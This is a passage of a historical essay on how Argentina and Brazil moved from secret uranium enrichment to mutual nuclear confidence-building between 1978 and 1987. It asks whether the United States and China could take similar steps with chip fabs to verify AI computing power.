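# From presidential visits to mutual nuclear safeguards in Argentina and Brazil, and whether the United States and China could take similar steps over chip plants

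## Enrichment plants, chip fabs and two pairs of rivals

In the late 1970s, generals governed both Argentina and Brazil, the two largest countries in South America. Both governments refused the main nuclear treaties and were starting secret work on uranium enrichment. The two countries moved toward mutual inspection in steps, with a joint presidential declaration in 1985, visits to each other's secret plants, a common accounting system in 1990 and a binding treaty in 1991. Since the early 1990s, inspectors from each country have checked the other's nuclear sites.

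The United States and China are rivals over another technology, the advanced computer chips that run artificial intelligence. In principle they could follow the same sequence as Argentina and Brazil, first showing each other a factory or two and later agreeing on real checks. Whether that is plausible depends on what each step in South America gave the other side. Judging that takes a little physics and some knowledge of the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes around 1980.

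### Enrichment, safeguards and peaceful explosions

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Chemistry cannot separate the two kinds of atom, so a plant has to use their tiny difference in weight. Engineers first turn the uranium into a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride. In gaseous diffusion, they pump the gas through membranes that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In a centrifuge, a fast-spinning rotor throws the heavier molecules outwards. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so plants link many stages into a cascade.

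Simple arithmetic shows why this worries people. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To raise that share to 4 per cent, a plant that wastes nothing must remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven in 175. To reach 90 per cent, it needs to remove only about 167 more. In the units engineers use for separation work, roughly two-thirds of the effort of making weapons uranium is over by the time the material is fit for a power reactor. The same machines can do the rest if their operators reconnect them or feed the product back through, and a neighbour looking at the plant from outside would see no difference.

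A second route to a bomb uses plutonium. Reactors make it as they run, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel. India took this route in May 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor that used American heavy water.

Safeguards are the measures (accounting, seals, cameras, inspections) used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In most countries the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies them. They can cover one imported plant or all the nuclear material in a country, which is called full-scope safeguards. Argentina accepted the narrower kind. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 15 July 1981* (1982), for example, covers a single power station, Atucha II, which a West German company was supplying. Such an agreement does not cover a home-built plant elsewhere in the country.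 Outsiders don't know how much uranium goes into that plant, how much comes out, or how enriched it is, so even an honest owner cannot prove that none is diverted to weapons.

The last of the nuclear concepts is the peaceful nuclear explosion, a blast meant for civil engineering, such as digging a canal or a harbour. The United States carried out 27 such tests under Project Plowshare, and the Soviet Union carried out 124 under its own programme. The device is technically indistinguishable from a weapon, so a government that claims the right to peaceful explosions is also claiming the right to build and test something that would work as a bomb. Argentina and Brazil both claimed that right for more than twenty years.

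### Two programmes outside the treaties

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) ran all of the country's nuclear work from 1950 and answered directly to the president. Its first power station, Atucha I, began operating in 1974 on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. Argentine planners had chosen this reactor design partly because they thought enrichment was beyond the reach of a country like theirs.

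They changed their minds in 1978. In March US President Jimmy Carter signed a law that barred American nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In June CNEA's leaders began a project to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, which the government kept secret until 1983. They picked a site near Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet about forty miles east of Bariloche. Technicians there spent four years accumulating 500 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. In February 1981 a pilot cascade of twenty stages enriched a sample of one gram. This laboratory result was a very long way from a bomb, but it showed that the home-made membranes worked.

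Roberto Ornstein, CNEA's head of international affairs from 1979 to 1995, said Argentina decided to enrich uranium because of Carter's policy. He was speaking at a 2012 meeting of former negotiators in Rio de Janeiro, and Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the transcript as *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). Former officials have reputations to protect, and Mallea and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the witnesses some 200 pages of documents from the period and pressing them where their accounts conflicted.

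Brazil's programme was messier. Its first power reactor, an American design, ran on enriched uranium, and after India's nuclear test the US government withdrew its guarantee to supply the fuel. In 1975 Brazil signed a very large contract with West Germany for reactors, an enrichment process and a small reprocessing plant. The Carter administration pressed the Germans to hold back the sensitive parts, and Brazilian scientists and officers lost faith in the deal. In 1979 President João Figueiredo, a general, approved a secret "parallel programme" outside safeguards, in which the army, navy and air force each pursued a different method of enrichment.

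In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) concludes from declassified files and interviews that Brazil's three simultaneous military enrichment projects were less alarming than they look. He finds that they were research laboratories aiming at low enrichment, and that they were separate because the services were competing for tight budgets. Some officers did want a weapons programme some day, but they never prevailed. The navy, which won the struggle for money and authority, argued against weapons and wanted a reactor to drive submarines. Spektor warns that documents on the Brazilian side are scarce, so this picture could still change.

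The navy chose centrifuges. After rotors of carbon steel and stainless steel failed, its engineers learned from a small imported sample how to make maraging steel. They first enriched uranium in 1982, and by 1985 they were testing a cascade of nine machines at Iperó in São Paulo State, a site later known as Aramar. The submarine plan could not by itself reassure a neighbour, since some navies fuel their submarines with weapons-grade uranium.

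Neither government had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which lets states that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons but requires every other member to renounce them and accept full-scope safeguards. Argentine and Brazilian diplomats called this discrimination. Carasales (1999), a retired ambassador who had been Argentina's chief delegate to the disarmament conference in Geneva, explains his country's reasons in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*. One was national pride, because it "did not seem right" to Argentines that foreigners should check what they had achieved by their own efforts. Another was bargaining power. When a foreign government hesitated to sell Argentina a technology, Argentine officials would say that the IAEA could safeguard it if the sale went ahead, but that otherwise Argentina would develop it alone without safeguards.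 This often worked, but only a country that had not already accepted full-scope safeguards could make such an offer. Argentina also hoped to export nuclear technology and feared that foreign inspectors would take its industrial secrets home.

Carasales writes to clear his country's name, so his insistence that Argentina never sought a weapon calls for the same caution as any advocate's claim. But he admits that Argentina had no project for a peaceful nuclear explosion, "not even a serious idea". He thinks the government probably defended its right to one so that it could respond if Brazil ever tested a device. Brazilian planners had every reason to see this policy as the hedge it was.

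The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 set out to make Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons. Argentina signed it but did not ratify it until 1994. Brazil ratified it early but was not yet bound by it. The treaty would take effect only once every eligible state had joined, unless a government waived that condition for itself, and Brazil did not. Both governments also read the treaty's article on peaceful nuclear explosions as permission to carry them out. Argentina disagreed with the IAEA as well, because the agency wanted it to sign the same safeguards agreement as NPT members.

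### The dam and the 1980 agreement

Argentina and Brazil's sharpest dispute in the 1970s was over dams on the Paraná river. In 1966 Brazil and Paraguay agreed to explore building one at Itaipu, less than ten miles from the Argentine border. Argentina and Paraguay planned another downstream, at Corpus. The quarrel was mainly about how high the Corpus reservoir should be. A high reservoir would back water up towards Itaipu and reduce the power Brazil could generate there, while a low one would reduce the power Argentina could generate at Corpus. The Argentine and Brazilian presidents met in 1972 but made no progress, and by the middle of the decade Argentine politicians and newspapers were treating Itaipu as proof that Brazil meant to dominate the continent.

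Figueiredo took office in March 1979 and wanted to settle the dispute over river levels. He had spent part of his childhood in Argentina, where his father was in exile. Oscar Camilión, then the Argentine ambassador, later praised him for thinking that good relations mattered more than five metres of water one way or the other. But the Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves recalled that the terms were practically ready before Figueiredo took office. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed a settlement that October. Camilión and Castro Neves both thought nuclear cooperation could not have gone ahead without it.

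The nuclear agreement followed on 17 May 1980, when Figueiredo was in Buenos Aires on the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian head of state in more than four decades. A draft agreement from 1968, held by the Wilson Center, already covered reactor studies, fuel and research. The official record in the Ministério das Relações Exteriores' *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (1980) lists the 1980 agreement among several, including accords on the Uruguay river, a bridge over the Iguaçu, animal health at the border and double taxation.

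The agreement named eight areas of cooperation and provided for exchanges of experts and joint working groups. Under an industrial protocol signed the same day, the Brazilian state company Nuclebrás would buy 160,000 metres of zircaloy tubing, the metal casing for reactor fuel, from CNEA, and the two would arrange a lease of 240 tonnes of uranium concentrate. In their joint declaration, the presidents affirmed that both programmes were exclusively peaceful and that both countries opposed the development of atomic weapons.

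None of these documents gave either side a way to check that statement. The agreement contained no non-proliferation provisions. The two governments traded fuel tubing but kept their most important plants, at Pilcaniyeu and in the Brazilian parallel programme, secret and outside safeguards. Still, both presidents whose governments settled the dam dispute and concluded this agreement were generals. Jorge Rafael Videla headed the Argentine junta, whose forces tortured and killed thousands of their own citizens. The popular account, in which elected civilians made peace after military rule ended, is therefore wrong about how the rapprochement began, as Spektor also argues. Historians still disagree about how much the two countries ever feared each other's programmes.

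### Fabs, lithography machines and export controls

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide by the AI policy think tank IAPS, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different kinds of machines, which add material to the wafer and remove it until a pattern of wires and circuits remains.

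The lithography machine prints that pattern with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer detail. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light of 193 to 248 nanometres and make a wide range of chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use far shorter wavelengths, which air absorbs, so they must operate in a near-perfect vacuum. The Dutch company ASML makes all EUV machines, and nobody can convert a DUV machine into one. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled for Congress by the USCC, a US commission on relations with China, describes EUV machines as required for the most advanced chips behind today's leading AI systems.

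The United States and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits this with holding the output of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, whose main customer is Huawei, has been buying more advanced DUV machines and using them in new ways. A fab can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same wafer several times than a single exposure allows, though this takes more steps and spoils more chips. The presence of a DUV machine in a fab is therefore poor evidence of what the fab makes.

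The number of chips matters as well as their quality. Developers train and run AI models on chips that do many calculations at once, and Phenicie wrote in *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* that a leading system already needed tens of thousands of them and that the number was growing.

Export controls are government rules on what companies may sell abroad. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes lists of controlled technologies from lists of forbidden uses and customers. Exporters of controlled items need a licence, which officials can refuse. The US government has tightened its controls on advanced chips since 2018. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called chipmaking equipment the foundation of the advanced technology stack and urged further limits on its sale to China.

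Carter's law looks like a forerunner of the American chip controls, and in Argentina the refusal of foreign technology did help to bring about a secret plant. The parallel is only partial, because China adopted its policy of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the controls began to tighten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The controls therefore did not prompt the policy, though they may have made Beijing more determined to carry it out.

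If the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing power goes into the most capable AI systems, or merely to tell each other how much they have, each would need a rough idea of how many advanced chips the other was making. Counting chips at the fabs is easier than finding them afterwards, because fabs are huge, fixed and few, and their machines come from a handful of suppliers, while finished chips are small, easy to move and spread across many buildings. Enrichment plants attract inspectors for a similar reason. The comparison is weaker on what counts as misuse. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is itself a warning sign, but an advanced AI chip has thousands of ordinary commercial uses, and an inspector can't tell from its circuits which one the buyer intends.

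### Visits and inspections

When politicians talk of opening a plant to a rival, they may mean a visit or an inspection. On a visit, the host decides what to show, and the guest has no right to check anything. In an inspection, the inspectors have a right to enter, under agreed rules, and compare what a government has declared with what is there.

In June 1974 Jorge Cosentino, the director of Argentina's Atucha I nuclear power station, received a delegation from Brazil's Superior War College. He explained how the reactor worked and said that CNEA had imported some 327 tons of heavy water to run it. He acknowledged that it produced plutonium and said that Argentina had no plans to reprocess it. He also invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn any details they wished. This was a generous offer, since the two governments were in the middle of the dam dispute, but the officers had only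 Cosentino's word and could not have found out if he was lying about the plutonium. The IAEA could have, because Atucha I was under safeguards and the agency's inspectors had the right to compare the plant's records with the fuel actually there.

A visit can still be useful. It is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a rival's intentions or activities easier to understand without limiting its capabilities. An engineer who walks through a plant can judge its size and condition, and learns whom to call afterwards. If the plant was secret, the invitation reveals that it exists. But a tour cannot establish that the host has no second plant, or that the machines will be doing the same work next month.

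Inspectors face a version of the same problem. They need a declaration to check against, and they will miss an undeclared site unless the rules let them look elsewhere. Inspectors are also much harder for a host to accept than guests are. The fear of losing industrial secrets that Carasales describes would be familiar to any chip company, whose settings for those hundreds of process steps are among its most valuable possessions. A host can choose what to show a visitor, so a government that rejected all foreign inspection of its home-built plants could still invite a neighbour's president to see one.

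## The 1985 declaration and the joint committee

The proposal that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites goes back to at least 1977, when Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, took it to both capitals without a mandate from the Carter administration. In his *Letter from US Congressman Paul Findley to Brazilian Vice-President* (1977), he proposed that the two governments renounce nuclear devices and accept mutual inspections of their facilities.

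Findley gave the letter to Brazil's vice-president, Adalberto Pereira dos Santos, on 7 September in Washington, where Pereira was attending the signing of the Panama Canal treaties. In *Report, Brazil, 'Official Mission to Washington, DC'*, Pereira (1977) got Findley's first name and party wrong and told his president that Findley spoke only for himself. He had given Brazil's usual answer, that it wanted nuclear energy and not nuclear arms, to end the conversation.

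The Brazilian foreign ministry rejected the plan at once. Argentine officials were more interested, and Mallea and colleagues found that these officials repeatedly raised mutual inspection with Brazil in later years. *American Seeds of ABACC* (Patti, 2018) identifies Findley's two points as the core ideas behind ABACC, the inspection agency the two countries created in 1991. Findley's plan clearly resembles ABACC, but the Argentines may have got the idea elsewhere. In their papers from 1985, they traced it to a political decision of 1984 and did not mention Findley.

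### A declaration that Brazil proposed and then dropped

Brazil was the first to propose renouncing nuclear explosives. On 3 December 1983, a week before Raúl Alfonsín became president of Argentina, the foreign minister of Brazil's last military government, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, met Alfonsín's future foreign minister, Dante Caputo. Guerreiro suggested that the two countries jointly declare that they had no intention of making nuclear explosives. Argentina had revealed its enrichment work at Pilcaniyeu only the month before, and the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* suggests that this news may have prompted the offer. It also reports that in January 1984 a State Department official told an Argentine diplomat that nuclear dialogue with the United States would improve if Argentina and Brazil made such a declaration,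 whether or not they joined the NPT.

Guerreiro's aide Roberto Abdenur and the Argentine under-secretary Jorge Sábato continued the talks during 1984. Abdenur (1985), in *Memorandum from Brazilian Ambassador Roberto Abdenur to Minister Saraiva Guerreiro*, recorded his argument that if either country built a nuclear device, even for peaceful use, a nuclear race would follow, because nobody could in practice tell a peaceful explosive from a military one. This contradicted his government's public position, and he stressed that it was a personal opinion he would not repeat to third parties. Sábato agreed, and also told him that Argentina would enrich uranium only to 20 per cent, a level that research reactors used.

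Alfonsín approved the idea of a declaration. President Figueiredo did not object in principle, but he wanted the bodies involved in Brazil's nuclear programme to examine it, and they could not agree. Some officials doubted the timing. Others feared that people would misread the declaration as a retreat from Brazil's claim to all nuclear technology. Abdenur had to tell Sábato that Brazil's refusal did not mean it was considering nuclear explosives and that, officially, he and Sábato had only been discussing a hypothesis.

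At the 2012 meeting that Mallea and colleagues transcribed, the diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves called the episode a "trial balloon", launched so that nobody would be responsible if it failed. Adolfo Saracho, who directed nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said at the same meeting that the Argentines had read Brazil's vague answers as a sign of internal dissent. So by the start of 1985 they knew that Brazilian diplomats were willing to sign more than the rest of their government would allow.

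### Argentina's offer of mutual guarantees

Alfonsín nevertheless asked for more. In February 1985 he told Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, that CNEA's technicians were studying a safeguards system that Latin America could run for itself. In March he announced the idea at a press conference, and diplomats from eight countries soon asked the Brazilian foreign ministry whether negotiations had begun. Neves fell ill before taking office and died in April, so the matter passed to his vice-president, José Sarney, who had never dealt with nuclear policy.

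Brazilian diplomats were wary. In a note of 30 April (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Information to the Chief of DEC, 'Nuclear Energy. Brazil-Argentina Relations.'*, 1985), they pointed out that a safeguards system would go much further than the declaration Brazil's agencies had just failed to agree on. They supposed that Alfonsín wanted to clear the Argentine programme of suspicion and needed to show the United States some flexibility while Argentina refinanced its foreign debt. They advised finding out more, so that Brazil could influence the project early rather than have to refuse it later.

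Saracho's office was preparing for the Brazilian foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, to visit Buenos Aires on 20 May. In *Memorandum No 294/85 from Ambassador Saracho to the Secretary of State*, Saracho (1985) called implementing "a mutual guarantee regime" the most important subject for the talks. He wrote that the agreement should assure each country that the other was not developing nuclear explosives, protect both countries' industrial secrets without restricting peaceful development, and help the two nuclear industries work together and win business in Latin America.

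Until the two sides had negotiated a full agreement, Saracho wanted them to declare that their programmes were exclusively peaceful, meet periodically to exchange information about their main facilities, and tell each other about new plants and significant changes to existing ones. He did not want to copy the IAEA's system. He argued that inspectors under such a system would need commercially valuable design information, and that both countries would be paying for routine inspections and surveillance of materials and equipment that could not by themselves make a weapon.

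The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum from the Argentine General Directorate for Nuclear Affairs and Disarmament* (1985), from the same office and dated a day earlier, goes further. It proposes possible visits by each country to the other's facilities, under conditions the two governments would agree case by case. Every visit would have needed the host's consent, so the plan was less firm than the "mutual inspections" historians and archivists often call it. In May 1985 Argentina had a clear political aim but had not decided how plants would be checked.

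Caputo put the idea to Setúbal, who replied that he would have to consult the rest of his government. The answer took six months.

### A general's remarks and a low-key protest

At the end of August the Brazilian press reported that the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, had spoken in favour of building a bomb. The Argentine ambassador, Rafael Vazquez, asked to see Setúbal the next working day. In *Cable from Rafael Vazquez, Argentinian Ambassador to Brazil, Requesting Meeting* (Vazquez, 1985), he told Buenos Aires that the general had already denied the story and that more denials would probably follow. He also wondered whether Argentina could use the affair to hurry the two presidents towards an agreement.

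Former officials still disagreed about the general when they met in 2012, though both sides may well have been right. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a friend of his and later Brazil's foreign minister, said Leônidas had never hidden that he would have acquired nuclear weapons if the decision had been his, but that few in the army agreed. Castro Neves suspected a quarrel over money. The navy and the air force had nuclear projects, while the army had only an unfunded plan for a graphite reactor, and talk of an Argentine bomb was a good argument for a larger budget.

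Another Brazilian diplomat, Sebastião do Rego Barros, remembered a briefing that Leônidas arranged for Setúbal during Sarney's first year. Officers warned that Argentina was a huge military power, that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war, and that the army would have to retreat as far north as Curitiba before making a stand. Roberto Ornstein of CNEA was astonished to hear this. He said Argentine planners had feared a Brazilian invasion so much that they left the border provinces without proper roads and bridges to slow it down. The stories got laughs in 2012 and may have been exaggerated over the years, but they show how badly each army misjudged the other. They also show that the officers were worried about conventional war, so counting uranium would not have been enough to make them feel safe.

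The next incident concerned the nuclear programme directly. On 10 October the head of the Pilcaniyeu plant told the Argentine foreign ministry that a Brazilian military aircraft had flown over the plant. According to Saracho's *Memorandum from the Argentine General Directorate for Nuclear Affairs and Disarmament* (1985), a Bandeirante of the Brazilian Air Force took off from Bariloche at 9.33 with a flight plan for Puerto Montt in Chile, to the west. It then turned around, which the route did not require, and crossed the plant at 9.47 and 9.50. Mallea and colleagues write of Brazilian planes making separate diversions, but Saracho described one plane making two passes.

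Saracho's memorandum gives only the Argentine account, and it does not establish who ordered the flight or why. The crew could have photographed little from the air beyond buildings and roads. Saracho suggested a mild response, a note of protest that Argentina could keep confidential so that it did not reach the press. The two presidents were due to meet in seven weeks, and he evidently did not want a public row.

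### Brazil's counter-proposal

By then Setúbal was preparing his own offer. On 29 October, his *Memorandum from Foreign Minister Olavo Setúbal to President Sarney* (Setúbal, 1985) recommended a joint statement on the peaceful purpose of both programmes and a working group to support nuclear cooperation. The memorandum is largely about foreign suppliers. Brazil's nuclear commission was struggling to get American permission to receive a measuring device it had already bought, and the French government had set unacceptable conditions on a sale of compressors. Setúbal hoped that a show of friendship between Brazil and Argentina would make suppliers less suspicious. He wanted Brazil to draft the statement so that nobody could take it for a concession to outside pressure.

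Setúbal took the idea of a working group from Brazil's dealings with the United States. The two governments had set one up on nuclear affairs around the time of President Reagan's visit in 1982, and he thought it had eased relations even though American law still restricted trade. He expected a group with Argentina to have more political effect, because the press would report on its meetings in Brasília and Buenos Aires and would then find it harder to write about a nuclear race.

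His officials also saw a tactical use for the working group. In a brief of 8 November, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Brazilian Ministry of Foreign Relations, 'Information for the Meeting on Nuclear Issues'* (1985), they predicted that Argentina would propose a system of reciprocal visits. They advised the Brazilian delegation to hold the working group back as a counter-proposal, since such a concrete offer could offset an Argentine plan that Brazil might wish to avoid. If the delegates needed a reason, they could argue that announcing talks on visits would invite still more foreign pressure. The officials cited an American mission that had recently tried to push India and Pakistan into nuclear negotiations.

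The two delegations met in Brasília on 12 November, and the meeting went much as the brief had predicted. The Argentines presented a draft declaration whose fourth point was a system of mutual guarantees. They argued that the system would prove both countries' intentions without the restrictions of the NPT or the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and would still allow nuclear propulsion. This last assurance was important to Brazil, whose navy wanted a nuclear submarine. The Brazilians called the arguments valid but thought it more prudent not to rush, and they offered the working group. The Argentines still asked them to study the guarantees seriously.

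The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum to President Sarney, 'Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Affairs.'* (1985), which Sarney received afterwards, contains a reason that the Brazilian delegates apparently did not share. The foreign ministry, the National Security Council and the nuclear commission had agreed informally that guarantees might be premature, and that someone would first have to work out how they would affect Brazil's interest in keeping "relative parity" with Argentina. Brazilian officials believed that Argentina was ahead in enrichment, and guarantees might have preserved that lead or at least exposed it.

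### What the presidents signed

Alfonsín and Sarney met for the first time on 29 and 30 November 1985, on either side of the border at the Iguaçu falls. Alfonsín volunteered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney, and Saracho later described this as a way to show that the old quarrel was over. On the second day the presidents signed the Joint Declaration on Nuclear Policy. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds the Argentine draft as *Brazil-Argentina Joint Statement on Regional Nuclear Policy* (1985), and the IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988) contains the signed text.

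| | Argentine draft | Signed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear energy | Peaceful purposes only | Peaceful purposes only |
| Cooperation | In all peaceful fields, open to other Latin American countries | The same, and also as a help against growing difficulties with foreign supply |
| Main decision | A system of mutual guarantees for nuclear materials, equipment and facilities | A joint working group |
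| Next step | A meeting, with its level and date still blank | A meeting of the group within 120 days |

The archive also holds another translation of the draft, mislabeled as the final declaration under the title *Brazil-Argentina Foz do Iguaçu Joint Declaration on Regional Nuclear Policy* (1985). Anyone who relies on that copy will wrongly conclude that the presidents agreed to mutual guarantees.

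A trace of the Argentine idea survived in the working group's tasks, which included setting up mechanisms to "safeguard the vital interests of peace, security and development" in South America. "Safeguard" here means "protect" and does not refer to nuclear safeguards. But the phrase was vague enough that Argentina could raise guarantees again whenever it liked, and Brazil could put them off.

The declaration firmly required only that both governments keep their programmes peaceful, cooperate closely, and convene the group within 120 days. Neither had to list its plants, admit visitors or report new facilities, although in May Saracho had wanted at least the reporting. The presidents also did not renounce peaceful nuclear explosions. Both governments had always classed such explosions as peaceful, so a test would arguably have been compatible with the text. The declaration did not condemn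 the spread of nuclear weapons, although Setúbal had suggested that it should. On this point it was weaker than the 1980 declaration, in which two generals said that their countries opposed the development of atomic weapons.

The declaration was more useful as a message to outsiders. In January 1986 the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations sent the Secretary-General a joint letter, *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives* (Muñiz and Maciel, 1986), asking him to circulate the text as an official document of the General Assembly.

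### From working group to Permanent Committee

The presidents put the working group under the two foreign ministries and drew its members from the nuclear commissions and nuclear companies. Foreign ministry control mattered because the technicians had the knowledge but also had plants to protect. According to Castro Neves, each part of the Brazilian nuclear establishment favoured safeguards on the work of the others. The navy was happy to see them applied to the air force, and the air force was happy to see them applied to the nuclear commission. Technicians alone would probably have cooperated on reactor fuel and avoided discussing verification, but with diplomats in charge the subject was likely to come up.

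The declaration left technical cooperation to the existing agreements, and the two governments soon added to these. Protocol 11, of 1986, committed each country to notify the other promptly of nuclear accidents and radiological emergencies, and provided for mutual assistance. Neither country gave up anything by signing it.

Alfonsín and Sarney signed Protocol 17 in Brasília on 10 December 1986. It gave the two nuclear commissions a programme of joint work on

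- high-density fuel for research reactors
- instruments and detectors, which each country could buy from the other on preferential terms
- the enrichment of stable isotopes, meaning those that are not radioactive
- nuclear and plasma physics
- safeguards techniques
- a feasibility study for a fast reactor
- methods of testing nuclear materials without damaging them.

Most of this was ordinary industrial cooperation. The study of a fast reactor was not a step toward restraint, since this type can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The item on safeguards techniques mattered most later, because inspectors who check each other's figures have to measure in the same way. The protocol tied this work to each country's existing commitments to the IAEA, so technicians could develop the methods together without addressing who would apply them to the secret plants.

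The new relationship had already been tested in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Brazil had drilled shafts at Serra do Cachimbo for a nuclear explosion. The Brazilian government quickly gave Argentina a paper explaining that the holes were for nuclear waste. Saracho recalled that relations were very good at the time and that the Argentines asked for nothing more. Their restraint kept the talks going, but they had no way to check the explanation, and the working group did not provide one.

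On 8 April 1988, during Alfonsín's visit to the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó, the presidents made the working group a standing body, which Nuclear Engineering International lists as the Permanent Committee on Nuclear Affairs. It would meet every 120 days, alternately in Argentina and Brazil, to discuss any nuclear subject of mutual interest and to propose political, technical and industrial initiatives. In 1985 the 120 days had been a deadline for a single meeting. Now officials would meet regularly, whether or not a summit was coming, and a delegation that wanted to avoid a subject would have to do so at every meeting. The committee still had no right to enter a plant, and in the same declaration the presidents reaffirmed their right to develop peaceful nuclear programmes "without restrictions".

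### What the delay cost

Brazil turned down mutual guarantees on 12 November 1985 and accepted a common accounting system with reciprocal inspections on 28 November 1990. The treaty that created ABACC followed in July 1991. By this measure, starting with a modest step delayed mutual safeguards by five years or a little more.

The true loss was probably smaller. The Argentine draft contained a promise to hold a meeting about guarantees but no method for carrying them out, so Brazil's signature would not have led to inspections in 1985. It is also unclear whether Sarney could have signed. Rubens Ricupero, his diplomatic adviser, told the 2012 meeting that Sarney depended on General Leônidas and could hardly have broken with him if the general had strongly opposed nuclear cooperation. Sarney denies that the military pressured him, as Fleck reports in *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão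 nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, though Fleck adds that Sarney's government was still resisting an inspection agreement in 1987. Both accounts can be true, since Sarney may have felt no pressure if he never proposed anything his generals would reject.

The wait did carry a risk, because each government had to rely on the other's word about uranium that no inspector had measured. If either had chosen to build a weapon in those years, the committee could have done little except ask questions. The Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó did not start operating until April 1988, so inspectors who began work before then could have followed it from the start.

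In return, Argentina got regular meetings with people who had refused to discuss verification at all, and when the two governments needed accounting rules, they already had a body to draft them. Brazil got time to catch up, and in September 1987 it announced that it too could enrich uranium. "It was as if we had tied the game," Ricupero said. He thought this made the later agreement possible, because the Brazilian nuclear establishment had been very hard to persuade while it was behind.

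## The visits to Pilcaniyeu, Aramar and Ezeiza

The Brazilian Air Force had used Serra do Cachimbo, in the south of the Amazonian state of Pará, since the 1950s, first as an emergency airstrip and later as a testing range. On 8 August 1986, *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled the two suspected test shafts there. The Brazilian government said in its paper to Argentina that it had kept the supposed waste store secret because environmental groups would have opposed it.

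At the 2012 meeting that Mallea and colleagues transcribed, Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's CNEA said the site did not look suitable for waste and that someone could have chosen it for an eventual nuclear test. But he and his colleagues saw no sign that Brazil was about to carry one out, and they guessed that one of the armed services had acted ahead of its government. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who saw the site in 1984 and 1985, thought it useless for either purpose because there was so much groundwater that the drillers lost their equipment. He also said that digging a test shaft before having a bomb was like building a house from the roof down.

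The suspicion had some basis, though. Castro Neves confirmed that the air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, had proposed a peaceful nuclear explosion for 14 March 1985, the day before a civilian president took over. Délio wanted to show what the military regime had achieved, using uranium enriched to 93 per cent that Brazil had bought from China for research reactors. He conceded in his proposal that Brazil lacked the technical means, and Castro Neves doubted that the small container of uranium was enough for an explosion. President Figueiredo reportedly called the idea "Délio's madness" and told his staff to forget it.

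It is unclear how much the shafts worried the Argentines. The former officials who met in 2012 remembered no great alarm, but at a 1996 workshop in Israel nobody challenged the view that the shafts seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. Mallea and colleagues also found that the negotiators tended to make the whole rapprochement sound smoother than it looks in the documents, so their 2012 recollections deserve somewhat less weight. In September 1986 *Folha* reported similar holes in Argentina too, and the head of CNEA had to deny that they were for nuclear tests.

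### Why Alfonsín invited Sarney

The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* presents the Cachimbo report as the event that led President Alfonsín to invite President Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The timing fits, but Argentine diplomats had suggested reciprocal visits in May 1985, more than a year before the report about the shafts. The report may have given Alfonsín the occasion to act on an idea he already had.

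Adolfo Saracho, who helped to organise the visit, gave a different reason. Argentina, India, Mexico, Tanzania, Sweden and Greece made up the Group of Six, which was pressing the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm, and Saracho thought that a government making this demand had to set an example. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar at the meeting, asked him whether Alfonsín had hoped that opening Pilcaniyeu would oblige Brazil to open its own plant. Saracho replied that they had considered this but that it was not the main point. A diplomat would be unlikely to call a friendly gesture a manoeuvre, but the Brazilians recognised it as one. Castro Neves remembered that the first reaction in Brasília was "we will have to open Aramar", the navy's enrichment site at Iperó.

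The guest therefore took a risk by accepting. Rex Nazaré, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against the exchange of visits because he expected one act of openness to create pressure for another. Castro Neves thought Nazaré was also protecting his own position, since any new initiative might upset the balance of power inside the Brazilian programme. Others worried that Brazil would look backward, and Castro Neves joked that he hoped it would look better than Argentina.

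Engineers had already begun to visit each other with much less ceremony. In December 1986 Brazil invited Argentine specialists to IPEN, the São Paulo research institute where it was developing centrifuges. That month the presidents signed a declaration in Brasília agreeing to exchange more visits, information and advice on their nuclear programmes.

### Pilcaniyeu, July 1987

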